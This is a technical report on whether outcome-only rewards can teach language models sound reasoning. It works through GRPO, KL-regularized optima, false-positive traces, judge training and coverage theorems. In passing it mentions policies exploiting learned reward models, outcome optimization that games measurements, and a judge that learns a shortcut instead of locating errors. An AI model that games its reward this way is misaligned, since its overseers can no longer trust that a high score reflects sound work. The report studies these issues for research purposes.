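# Outcome reward and sound reasoning: when feedback on final answers can and cannot teach correct reasoning

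## Right answers, sound reasoning and two kinds of reward

Outcome reward is a training signal for language models that depends only on the final answer. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer, a program compares the answer with a key, and the attempt scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Process reward, the main alternative, scores the individual steps of the reasoning. Outcome reward takes much less work because nobody has to read the reasoning, but this also means a model can reason badly and still get the reward.

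Take a small problem. A school hires 3 minibuses with 14 seats each, and 5 seats stay empty. How many people travel? Here are three ways to arrive at 37:

- 3 × 14 = 42, and 42 − 5 = 37.
- 3 × 14 = 32, and 32 − 5 = 37. The solver forgets to carry a ten in the multiplication, then forgets to pay back a borrowed ten in the subtraction, and the two errors cancel.
- "Probably 37."

An answer check gives all three a score of 1, and the difference shows up only on other problems. If the 5 were extra passengers instead of empty seats, the second solver would get 32 + 5 = 37, but the right answer would be 47.

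### How answer scores train a model

The trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next step a probability, and the base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins. The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer, a step or a proof passes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer.

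A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy makes a group of attempts at one problem and the verifier scores each of them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage: how much better it did than its peers. The update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write a simplified version in one line:

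$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, q is the problem, y_i is the i-th of G attempts, r_i is its reward, r̄ and σ are the group's mean reward and standard deviation, and π_θ(y_i | q) is the policy's probability of producing that attempt. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model. If every attempt in the group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group's rewards.

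Suppose the group consists of the three attempts above and a fourth that multiplies correctly but subtracts wrongly: 3 × 14 = 42, 42 − 5 = 36. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. With outcome reward, GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or piece of a word). So the false line "3 × 14 = 32" gets +0.58. The true line "3 × 14 = 42" gets +0.58 from the sound attempt and −1.73 from the fourth, a net push downwards.

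Four attempts are a tiny sample. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known report of training on final answers, describes 16 attempts per question, 32 questions per update and 10,400 updates. Over that many groups of attempts, the result depends on how often each kind of reasoning ends in a right answer.

### The two rewards, defined

An attempt at a problem x is a sequence of steps y = (y_1, …, y_T). An outcome reward is a single number R(x, y) that is the same for any two attempts at x with the same final answer. A process reward is a list of numbers, one for each step, where the number for step t depends on the problem and the steps up to and including t. Process supervision is training that uses this step feedback, whether it comes from people, a program or a learned model.

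Under outcome supervision, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines it, the learner observes every intermediate state and lacks only the labels that mark each step as valid or invalid. It has to infer each label from how often attempts containing a given step succeed.

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO for process reward. This version normalises all the step scores in the group together, and the advantage at any point is the sum of the normalised scores from there to the end of the attempt. The table applies both versions to the four minibus attempts, assuming a grader gives 1 to each true step and 0 to each false or unsupported one.

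| Attempt | Push under outcome reward | Step scores | Push under process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +0.58 throughout | 1, 1 | +2.31, then +1.15 |
| Two errors that cancel | +0.58 throughout | 0, 0 | −1.73, then −0.87 |
| Guess | +0.58 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Right product, then a slip | −1.73 throughout | 1, 0 | +0.29, then −0.87 |

Step scores reward the correct multiplication in both attempts that contain it, but they usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and which a policy can learn to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine step scores with outcome rewards, describes outcome rewards as sparse but hard to game as long as the verifier is trustworthy.

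The theoretical literature also uses "outcome" in a second sense. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the outcome reward as one number whose expected value is the *sum* of the step rewards, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, likewise use the total. If the step rewards are the correctness marks in the table, the sound attempt totals 2 and the cancelling errors total 0. A learner who receives that total has information that no answer check provides. An answer check fits this definition if every step reward except the last is set to zero, but then the "process" reward contains nothing about the earlier steps either. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, stay closer to practice by using a reward that depends on the attempt only through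 its final token.

### Right or wrong, sound or unsound

A trace is sound when its steps are correct and together establish the answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) expresses the correctness of a solution as the product of its step verdicts, each 0 or 1, so one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. That formula alone would accept "37" with no steps at all, because there is no wrong step to reject. Wen and colleagues therefore ask for a trace that is both logically accurate and complete.

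Three numbers describe how a policy does on a given problem. Let s be the share of its traces that are sound, a the chance of a right answer given a sound trace, and b the chance of a right answer given an unsound one. (Wen and colleagues use the same quantities under other letters.) With s = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a hundred attempts divide on average like this:

| | Sound trace | Unsound trace |
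|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | s·a: 27 attempts | (1 − s)·b: 14 attempts (false positives) |
| **Wrong answer** | s·(1 − a): 3 attempts | (1 − s)·(1 − b): 56 attempts |

Outcome reward separates the top row from the bottom row, but a teacher would want to separate the left column from the right. Sound reasoning can end up in the bottom-left cell if a model derives 37 and then writes 73 in the answer box, or if a crude verifier rejects "thirty-seven".

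Most of the problems come from the top-right cell, which holds solutions with a correct result and a flawed derivation. A verifier that checks only the outcome accepts these false positives. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, devotes a subset to them. In the example, they make up 14% of all attempts but 34% of the right answers (14 of 41). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the second kind of figure as trace error.

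### Soundness is not faithfulness

A trace can be sound and still have little to do with how the model found its answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and valid (their word for sound) when its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

The minibus problem shows that a trace can be faithful without being sound, and the reverse. If a model really does compute 32 and then gets 37 from it, its trace is faithful but unsound. The trace would be sound but unfaithful if another model, trained on data that included this exact problem, recalled 37 at once and wrote out 3 × 14 = 42 and 42 − 5 = 37 because solutions usually look like that.

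Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing a trace by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If someone replaces 42 with 52 in the second model's trace and the model still answers 37, the model probably didn't use the trace to reach its answer. The test can mislead, because a model that checks its steps might correct the planted error.

Step feedback measures only whether the written steps are sound. A grader who marks "3 × 14 = 42" as correct would give it the same mark whether or not the model used that line to reach its answer.

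### Three gaps to close

The question of whether outcome reward can "close the gap" with process reward has at least three meanings, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether every policy that earns the highest possible reward reasons soundly. Ran-Milo and colleagues study a task in which a small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) receives two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. One policy walks straight along the chain. Another steps mostly backwards and occasionally forwards, and can take arbitrarily many steps to reach the end. Both can come arbitrarily close to full reward. The second policy is more inefficient than unsound, but the example shows that a near-perfect score need not identify the procedure that produced it.

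Even when the same policy is best under both kinds of feedback, a learner may need far more attempts to find it with one than with the other. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps in which a learner with outcome reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in d, the dimension of the reward function. With step rewards, known algorithms come within ε of the best policy after roughly d²/ε² attempts.

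Or it may concern where a particular training algorithm ends up when it starts from a particular base model. On the chain task, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that gradient training on answers alone finds the direct walk if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. Without these easy problems, the policy stays essentially where it began, even after exponentially long training. Both cases use the same reward rule and differ only in the mix of problems.

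### What a separation theorem shows

A separation theorem proves that one kind of feedback achieves a goal that another cannot, or achieves it with far fewer samples. The two-step problem of Chen and colleagues gives such a theorem. The proof needs only one family of problems on which the weaker feedback does badly, so that feedback may still do well on others. The same paper proves that outcome reward is enough, with a number of samples polynomial in the number of steps, under conditions on the problem and on the functions the learner can represent. The main condition is coverage, which roughly means that some fixed collection of data must include every step that any candidate policy would take. The two-step problem fails to meet at least one of the conditions that keep the required number of samples small.

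Small changes in the assumptions can determine whether finer feedback helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an attempt of H steps into m segments and gives the learner one piece of feedback for each. If the feedback is binary, the bounds on the learner's losses contain the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest reward a step can carry. For 20 steps and r_max = 1, that factor is about 22,000 with one segment and about 150 with two. If the feedback is the sum of the rewards in the segment, extra segments hardly help.

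*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that step feedback can require fewer examples than outcome feedback, by a factor that grows like n/log n for a chain of n steps. That factor is about 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100. Jia and colleagues prove that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The results are consistent because n/log n grows more slowly than n and so fits inside a polynomial factor, but a factor of twenty is still a large difference for someone paying for the labels.

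### From step labels to answer checks

The early case for supervising steps was partly about safety. The research organisation Ought argued in 2022 that systems which optimise for measured outcomes will eventually game the measurements, and that long-range forecasting and policy often have no outcomes to measure. Ought also worried that developers would come to train on outcomes anyway, because end-to-end optimisation nearly always improves whichever metric they track. The same year, Uesato and colleagues published the first full comparison of the two approaches on a language task. Answer-only training matched step-based training on final answers but not on the quality of the reasoning traces. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case for step labels, using 800,000 of them to train a model that picks the best of many solutions. It did not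 use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions.

In 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* shifted practice toward rewarding final answers. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The developers avoided learned reward models for these tasks, both outcome and process, because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the end of the year, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the standard method for drawing out strong chain-of-thought reasoning.

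The traces were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. This reward applies to the trace, but it measures the proportion of words in the target language, not whether the steps are correct. The AIME score does not show whether the reasoning is sound either, because it depends only on the final numerical answers.

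## What an answer-only reward leaves undetermined

Outcome reward gives every right answer the same score, so the score alone doesn't determine how a policy should divide its attempts between sound and unsound ways of reaching right answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point with an exchange argument. If we swap which of the attempts accepted by a verifier are truly correct, the expected reward and its derivatives stay the same, so a training method that uses only the reward makes the same updates before and after the swap. The same argument applies to soundness. If training on answers does favour sound reasoning, the cause must be something other than the score of a single attempt, such as the tendencies of the base model or the fact that sound reasoning succeeds on more problems.

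### The best policy under a penalty

Training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's attempts, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With a penalty of weight λ, training on one problem tries to maximise

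$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where r(y) is the reward of attempt y and π₀ is the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Require the probabilities to sum to one, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero. This gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/λ + a constant, or

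$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best policy is the base policy with every attempt reweighted by exp(reward/λ). A small λ means a weak penalty and a strong reweighting.

When rewards are 0 or 1, this formula multiplies the base model's probability of every right attempt by the same factor, e^(1/λ)/Z. The ratio between the probabilities of any two right attempts therefore stays the same as in the base model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this for any two attempts with equal rewards, at every penalty strength, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

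Applying the result to soundness takes one more step, and that derivation is this report's own. In the base model, right answers with sound traces make up s·a of all attempts and false positives make up (1 − s)·b. Both get the same factor, so the share of sound traces among right answers is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}$$

before training and after it, whatever λ is. With s = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, right answers start at 41% of attempts, and 27/41 of them, about 66%, are sound.

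The share of sound traces among *all* attempts does rise, because training removes wrong answers and most of those are unsound. Before training, 59 of every hundred attempts are wrong, and 56 of those 59 are unsound. At λ = 1, the best policy is right 65% of the time and sound 45% of the time. At λ = 0.1, it is right more than 99.9% of the time, but only 66% of its traces are sound, and weakening the penalty further doesn't raise that share. False positives meanwhile rise from 14 to 34 in every hundred attempts, which someone who looked only at accuracy would miss.

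The same result follows from taking the penalty apart, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Write P for the new policy's accuracy and p for the base model's, and use + and − for a policy restricted to its right or its wrong answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)+P\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi_0^+)+(1-P)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\pi_0^-)$$

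where KL(P‖p) compares just the two accuracies. The reward depends only on P. Starting from the base model's odds, moving probability from one right answer to another adds to the penalty and earns nothing, even if the move is from an unsound trace to a sound one. The split also works with the two policies swapped inside the KL divergence, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that some GRPO implementations may in effect penalise that reversed version.

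All of this depends on right answers receiving exactly the same reward, and a small difference is enough to break the tie. GX-Chen and colleagues take two attempts that start out equally likely and give one of them 0.1 more reward. At λ = 0.001, a commonly used value, the best policy makes that attempt more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A grader that reliably took a tenth of a point off false positives would therefore all but eliminate them from the best policy, but recognising them is hard.

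### What happens without the penalty

If λ is exactly zero, there is no single best policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies then earn the maximum reward, since any policy that produces only right answers does so. The reasoning of these policies could be sound anywhere from always to never. The graph task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, where different walks can earn essentially full reward, is a related case. Dymetman also proves that as λ shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the best policy approaches the base model conditioned on being right, or the "filtered model". In the running example, 66% of the filtered model's traces are sound. Bayes' rule describes this kind of conditioning on evidence, which fits the title of an earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

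Some researchers now recommend dropping the penalty, so it matters which of the many perfect policies training reaches. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that policy-gradient training with 0/1 rewards amounts to repeatedly conditioning the current policy on right answers and then fitting the model to the result. Under the idealised assumption that every fit is exact, this process converges to the perfect policy closest to the base model, which is again the filtered model.

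Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reach a different conclusion for GRPO. The more often the policy produces a correct solution, the more times that solution appears in each group of attempts and is reinforced. For two correct solutions y₁ and y₂, they find that the expected change in the log-odds at each update is proportional to π(y₁) − π(y₂), so the more common solution becomes even more common relative to the other. They tested this on a small policy with three correct outputs, and probability concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start. When the outputs started out equally likely, probability concentrated on an arbitrary one.

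Here a "solution" can stand for a cluster of attempts that use the same strategy. If all the sound right answers in the running example form one cluster and all the false positives form another, the clusters start at 27% and 14%, so the drift favours sound reasoning. If s is 0.1 instead, they start at 9% and 18%, and the drift favours the false positives, even though a sound trace is still far more likely than an unsound one to end in a right answer. Real false positives probably come in many varieties, each forming its own small cluster, which would make this outcome less likely.

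Real networks also can't represent every possible policy, and Dymetman argues that this pushes them away from the filtered model. In a toy example with five outputs, three of them right, one candidate policy is right 93% of the time and stays very close to the filtered model's proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If the penalty for departing from the base model is weak enough, the second policy scores better. When a network can't represent the exact optimum, a few points of accuracy can therefore outweigh closeness to the base model's odds, and the effect on soundness depends on which kinds of reasoning most reliably lead the network to right answers.

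### When the model has to choose a method

The fixed share of 66% assumes that training can adjust every attempt separately. To get from 41% correct answers to nearly 100%, the best policy keeps the unsound traces that happen to work on this problem and discards the others, which raises b from 0.2 to almost 1. A model might manage that on a problem that appears many times in training. It can't on a new problem, because a solver who forgets to carry a ten can't know whether a later slip will cancel the error.

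So change that one assumption. Suppose the model must pick one method for all problems, and that each method has a fixed accuracy: a for the sound method and b for the unsound one. The average reward of a method is now just its accuracy. The penalty depends only on how often the model picks each method, since nothing after that choice can change. The same reweighting formula then applies to methods instead of attempts:

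$$\frac{s^*}{1-s^*}=\frac{s}{1-s}\;e^{(a-b)/\lambda}$$

where s* is the share of sound traces under the best policy. The two-method derivation with s, a and b is again this report's own, but the general formula, for any number of methods, is a theorem of Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*.

With a − b = 0.7 and λ = 0.1, the odds of the sound method grow by a factor of e⁷, about 1,100. They start at 3 to 7 and end at about 470 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. The table compares the two cases.

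| Penalty weight λ | Each attempt adjustable: right | Each attempt adjustable: sound | One method for all problems: right | One method for all problems: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41% | 30% | 41% | 30% |
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 52% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 65% | 85% | 93% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 66% | 90% | 99.8% |

The more flexible policy, which can choose a method for each problem, earns more reward but reasons worse. A policy that uses one method for all problems can't exceed 90% accuracy, because the sound method fails one time in ten, but it can get near 90% only by reasoning soundly almost every time. Rewarding correct answers teaches sound reasoning in this case because the model can't use an unsound method only on the problems where it happens to give the right answer.

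It also works only if a is larger than b, the same condition under which Wen and colleagues prove that sound traces have a positive average advantage. If both methods are always right, the exponent is zero and the odds don't change. If the unsound method is always right and the sound one is wrong 10% of the time, training on answers makes sound reasoning rarer. Its share falls from 30% to 14% at λ = 0.1, and approaches zero as λ does. This could happen on problems whose answers the model has memorised, where recall is more accurate than calculation.

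Even when the sound method is the best one, training may take a long time to find it. Chen, Li and Zou study this without a penalty, for a simple policy that stores a separate number for each choice. If the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the accuracy of every method but the best, the best method takes over quickly. The running example meets this condition, since 41% is more than 20%. Suppose instead that the model uses a sound method with 90% accuracy 5% of the time, a shortcut with 50% accuracy 70% of the time, and guessing, with 10% accuracy, the other 25%. Overall accuracy is then 42%, less than the shortcut's 50%, so at first training strengthens the shortcut as well. Their theorem guarantees that training eventually leaves this phase, but its upper bound on the time this takes can grow faster than exponentially as the sound method gets rarer.

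*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) examines tasks in which the model must choose the right subtask at each step. It finds that if the base model picks the correct subtask too rarely, training can strengthen inferior reasoning traces that reach the right answer only some of the time.

### Where real models lie

Several experiments suggest that training on answers does select among methods. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small language model arithmetic problems in a number system of 11 elements with scrambled names, so that it couldn't use arithmetic it already knew. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. They first taught the model to work forwards and to work backwards, without teaching it when to use each strategy. Each strategy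 was nearly perfect on the problems it suited but right only about 55–65% of the time on the others.

Then they trained the model with GRPO on longer problems, using only answer checks. Accuracy rose to at least 95% on both kinds of problem, mainly because the model learned to work forwards on one kind and backwards on the other. Models with only one strategy levelled off at about 60% or 50%. Both strategies are sound, so the experiment is evidence that training selects for reliability, and training would presumably have selected a reliable shortcut just as readily.

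Chen, Li and Zou found something similar in number puzzles, long sums and competition mathematics. After training, models used the more successful patterns of reasoning more often, while each pattern's success rate often stayed about the same, as the method-level formula assumes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes few tokens, mostly at points where the model's choice between branches of reasoning is uncertain. A change at such a point affects everything after it, so it is more like choosing a method than adjusting one finished attempt.

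But the model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained matched its method to the type of problem, and that ability can make sound reasoning less common. Suppose the unsound method is always right on a recognisable 20% of problems and always wrong on the rest, while the sound method is right 90% of the time everywhere. On average b is still 0.2. As the penalty vanishes, a model that must use one method throughout will end up sound on nearly every problem. A model that can recognise the 20% will use the unsound method there, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 92% and lowers its share of sound traces to 80%.

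The best evidence for something like the fixed share comes from *FAPO*, by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They used a language model to check right answers from three other models, and it found faulty reasoning in 20–40% of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with answer checks. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30%. This is consistent with the attempt-by-attempt formula rather than the method-level formula, which predicts that false positives nearly disappear when a is much larger than b.

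The match may be partly a coincidence, because the formula concerns a single problem and Ding and colleagues report an average over many. They also found that flawed solutions are most common on problems the model rarely gets right. As training goes on, the model begins to solve harder problems, often through flawed solutions, and this could hide an improvement on the problems it could already solve. Their training objective also has no penalty term, so the formula applies only if training without a penalty behaves as *RL's Razor* describes.

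How often luck produces a right answer also depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers from invalid reasoning are very rare on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, because a bad derivation seldom reaches the one right answer among many possible ones. This seems to conflict with the 20–40% that Ding and colleagues found, though they used different problems and a different model as judge. When the task was to say which of two responses is better, so that a random guess would be right half the time, models often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique.

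### An information bound for judges

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only verdicts can teach careful checking, even though it seems a poor way to do so. They train a model to judge solutions written by someone else. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, with no check on the step labels.

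Their analysis uses these variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The true labels of the solution's steps |
| D | Whether the solution's final answer is right |
| R | The model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason |
| Z | The thought it writes |
| P_e | The probability that its verdict, which depends only on R and Z, is wrong |

The entropy H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D, in bits, that remains once R is known. The mutual information I(Z; D | R) is the part of that uncertainty that the thought removes. H_b(P_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e. The first theorem is

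$$I(Z;D\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)$$

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which implies that a verdict with error rate P_e leaves at most H_b(P_e) of uncertainty about D. R and Z together determine the verdict, so they leave no more uncertainty about D than the verdict does. If the model couldn't tell the outcome beforehand and its verdict is usually right, the thought must have supplied the missing information.

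The second theorem moves from the outcome to the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;I(Z;D\mid R)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

Here the last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when all the step labels are known. The proof expands the information that Z carries about Y and D together in two different orders and compares the results. Combining the theorems gives

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

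The thought must carry information about the steps if the verdict is hard to see at a glance, the model usually judges correctly, and the steps largely determine the outcome. Suppose half the solutions are right, R doesn't help predict which, the steps completely determine the outcome, and the model errs 5% of the time. The lower bound on this information is then 1 − 0.29 − 0 = 0.71 bits.

The bound becomes empty when any of these conditions fails badly enough. False positives can cause this by loosening the link between steps and outcome. For example, if s = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, Y records only whether the whole solution is sound, and R again gives no hint, then the bound is 0.33 − H_b(P_e), which is below zero once the error rate passes about 6%. A judge that recognised soundness perfectly and accepted exactly the sound solutions would be wrong about the final answer 17% of the time.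 The bound would therefore guarantee nothing about this judge, even though its thoughts would contain complete information about soundness.

The assumption about R is also stronger than it looks. The problem and the solution together determine whether the answer is right, so if R preserves the full text of both, H(D | R) is zero and the bound is vacuous, however much work it would take to extract the verdict. Fan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a single pass through the network isn't enough to reach the verdict, but entropy doesn't measure how much computation that takes.

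D is a yes-or-no variable, so the bound never exceeds one bit, whereas stating where the first error falls in a ten-step solution, or that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. A thought that contained only "this solution is wrong" could satisfy the bound, as could a judge that solved the problem itself and compared the final answers without reading the steps.

Experiments must therefore determine whether judges learn to check steps, and the results are strong. Fan and colleagues trained judges on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome and tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. One 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, and another's from 63.8 to 77.7. A competing method that trained the second model on step labels estimated from repeated attempts reached 61.7. Two annotators with PhD-level training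 examined 60 of that model's judgments and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and explained it accurately in 38 of those.

The model seems to need to write out its reasoning before giving labels. When the researchers asked for labels with no reasoning first, training improved the ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. The comparison is imperfect because without the reasoning the model gave almost the same output every time, and GRPO can't learn from a group of identical attempts. The prompt also tells the model to go through the solution and find the first error in reasoning. Checking the steps gives better verdicts than glancing at them, so training may be strengthening a method that the prompt supplied, much as in the method-level formula.

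A further control used the same base model, trained to solve problems and again rewarded only for right answers. Its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8, so the gain came from practice at judging, not from answer rewards in general. On tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, judges improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Failures on these tasks often come from something the model never did, so there is no clearly wrong step for a judge to find.

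One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed in the way we would expect from the method-level formula. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for predicting that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the same model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and kept its gains.

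## Theorems that find no large gap between answer feedback and step feedback

Even if sound reasoning earns the most reward, a learner still has to discover it from outcome reward alone. Jia and colleagues prove that the added difficulty, compared with learning from step feedback, is only polynomial in the number of steps. Their proof depends on how well the data cover each step. The conventional view, as they describe it, was that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder because a long attempt can combine its steps in exponentially many ways.

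### Recovering step rewards from totals

The learner works from a fixed set of attempts and can't make new ones. Each attempt has H steps. Before step h the learner is in state x_h, and it then takes step y_h and moves to the next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and step. Every policy in the analysis also chooses its step based only on the current state. Together these assumptions give the Markov property, which means that once we know the current state, what follows doesn't depend on how the learner reached it.

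Each state-step pair has a fixed reward r*(x_h, y_h), and the rewards of an attempt add up to a total R between 0 and 1. The data include the states and steps of each attempt, along with all H rewards under process supervision but only their total under outcome supervision. A data policy π_D produced the attempts, and the goal is to learn a policy π with a high expected total, J(π).

To fill in the missing rewards, the learner starts with N candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. It picks the candidate whose totals come closest to the recorded totals of the n attempts:

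$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(x_h^{(i)},y_h^{(i)})-R^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

A two-step case shows how total scores can reveal the relative values of single steps. At each step the options are A and B, and the attempts AA, AB and BA have total scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. AA scores 0.2 more than BA, so A is worth 0.2 more than B at the first step. AA scores 0.3 more than AB, so A is worth 0.3 more than B at the second. BB must therefore score 0.3, even though nobody has tried it. The totals don't determine the value of A at each step, which might be 0.3 at the first and 0.5 at the second, or 0.4 at both. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because every attempt contains one first step and one second step.

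The full procedure splits the data in half. The learner fits r̂ on one half, uses it to write step rewards into the other half, and hands the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds how far the fitted rewards can misjudge a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi)\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

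where J_r̂(π) is the expected total under the fitted rewards, and ≲ hides a constant. To get this error below ε, the learner needs a number of attempts that grows like H³·C_step/ε². The final policy then falls short of the best one by at most the error of the step-reward algorithm plus an error of this size.

### Coverage of steps and coverage of attempts

C_step measures how well the data cover the steps that π would take. Write d^π(x_h, y_h) for the probability that an attempt by π passes through state x_h and takes step y_h there. Then

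$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi)=\max_{h,\,x_h,\,y_h}\frac{d^{\pi}(x_h,y_h)}{d^{\pi_D}(x_h,y_h)},\qquad C_{\text{attempt}}(\pi)=\max_{y}\frac{d^{\pi}(y)}{d^{\pi_D}(y)}$$

The second coefficient makes the same comparison for whole attempts. It is never smaller than the first, and it can be exponentially larger.

Suppose a chain has 20 steps with options A and B at each step, and the state is just the step number. The data policy picks between them with equal probability, and we want to evaluate the policy that always picks A. At each step, this policy picks A with probability 1 and the data policy does so with probability 1/2, so C_step is 2. The data policy produces the complete attempt AAA…A with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so C_attempt is 1,048,576. We would need about a million attempts to expect to see the target attempt once, but half of all attempts contain A at any given step.

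If the amount of data needed to learn from totals depended on C_attempt, going from 20 steps to 40 would multiply it by another million. In Theorem 1, it depends on C_step, which stays at 2, and on H³, which grows eightfold.

The basic procedure needs good coverage of every policy that the step-reward algorithm might return, because a mistake in r̂ could make an unusual policy look better than it is. Jia and colleagues also give a version that needs good coverage of only the best policy. It keeps every model of the problem that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case result across those models.

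### Why the errors can't hide by cancelling

Step-level coverage is not obviously enough. Let f = r̂ − r* be the error in the fitted rewards, so that f(y) is the total error on attempt y. Fitting totals makes f(y) small on attempts like those in the data. But f(y) can be zero when one step has an error of +0.3 and another has an error of −0.3, and a new policy might combine the steps differently so that the errors no longer cancel.

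Suppose every attempt passes through a state X. Two routes lead into X, with accumulated errors of +0.3 and −0.3, and two routes lead out, with errors of −0.3 and +0.3. If every attempt in the data took either the first route in and the first route out, or the second in and the second out, the errors would cancel in every total. A policy that swapped the pairings would be off by 0.6 on every attempt.

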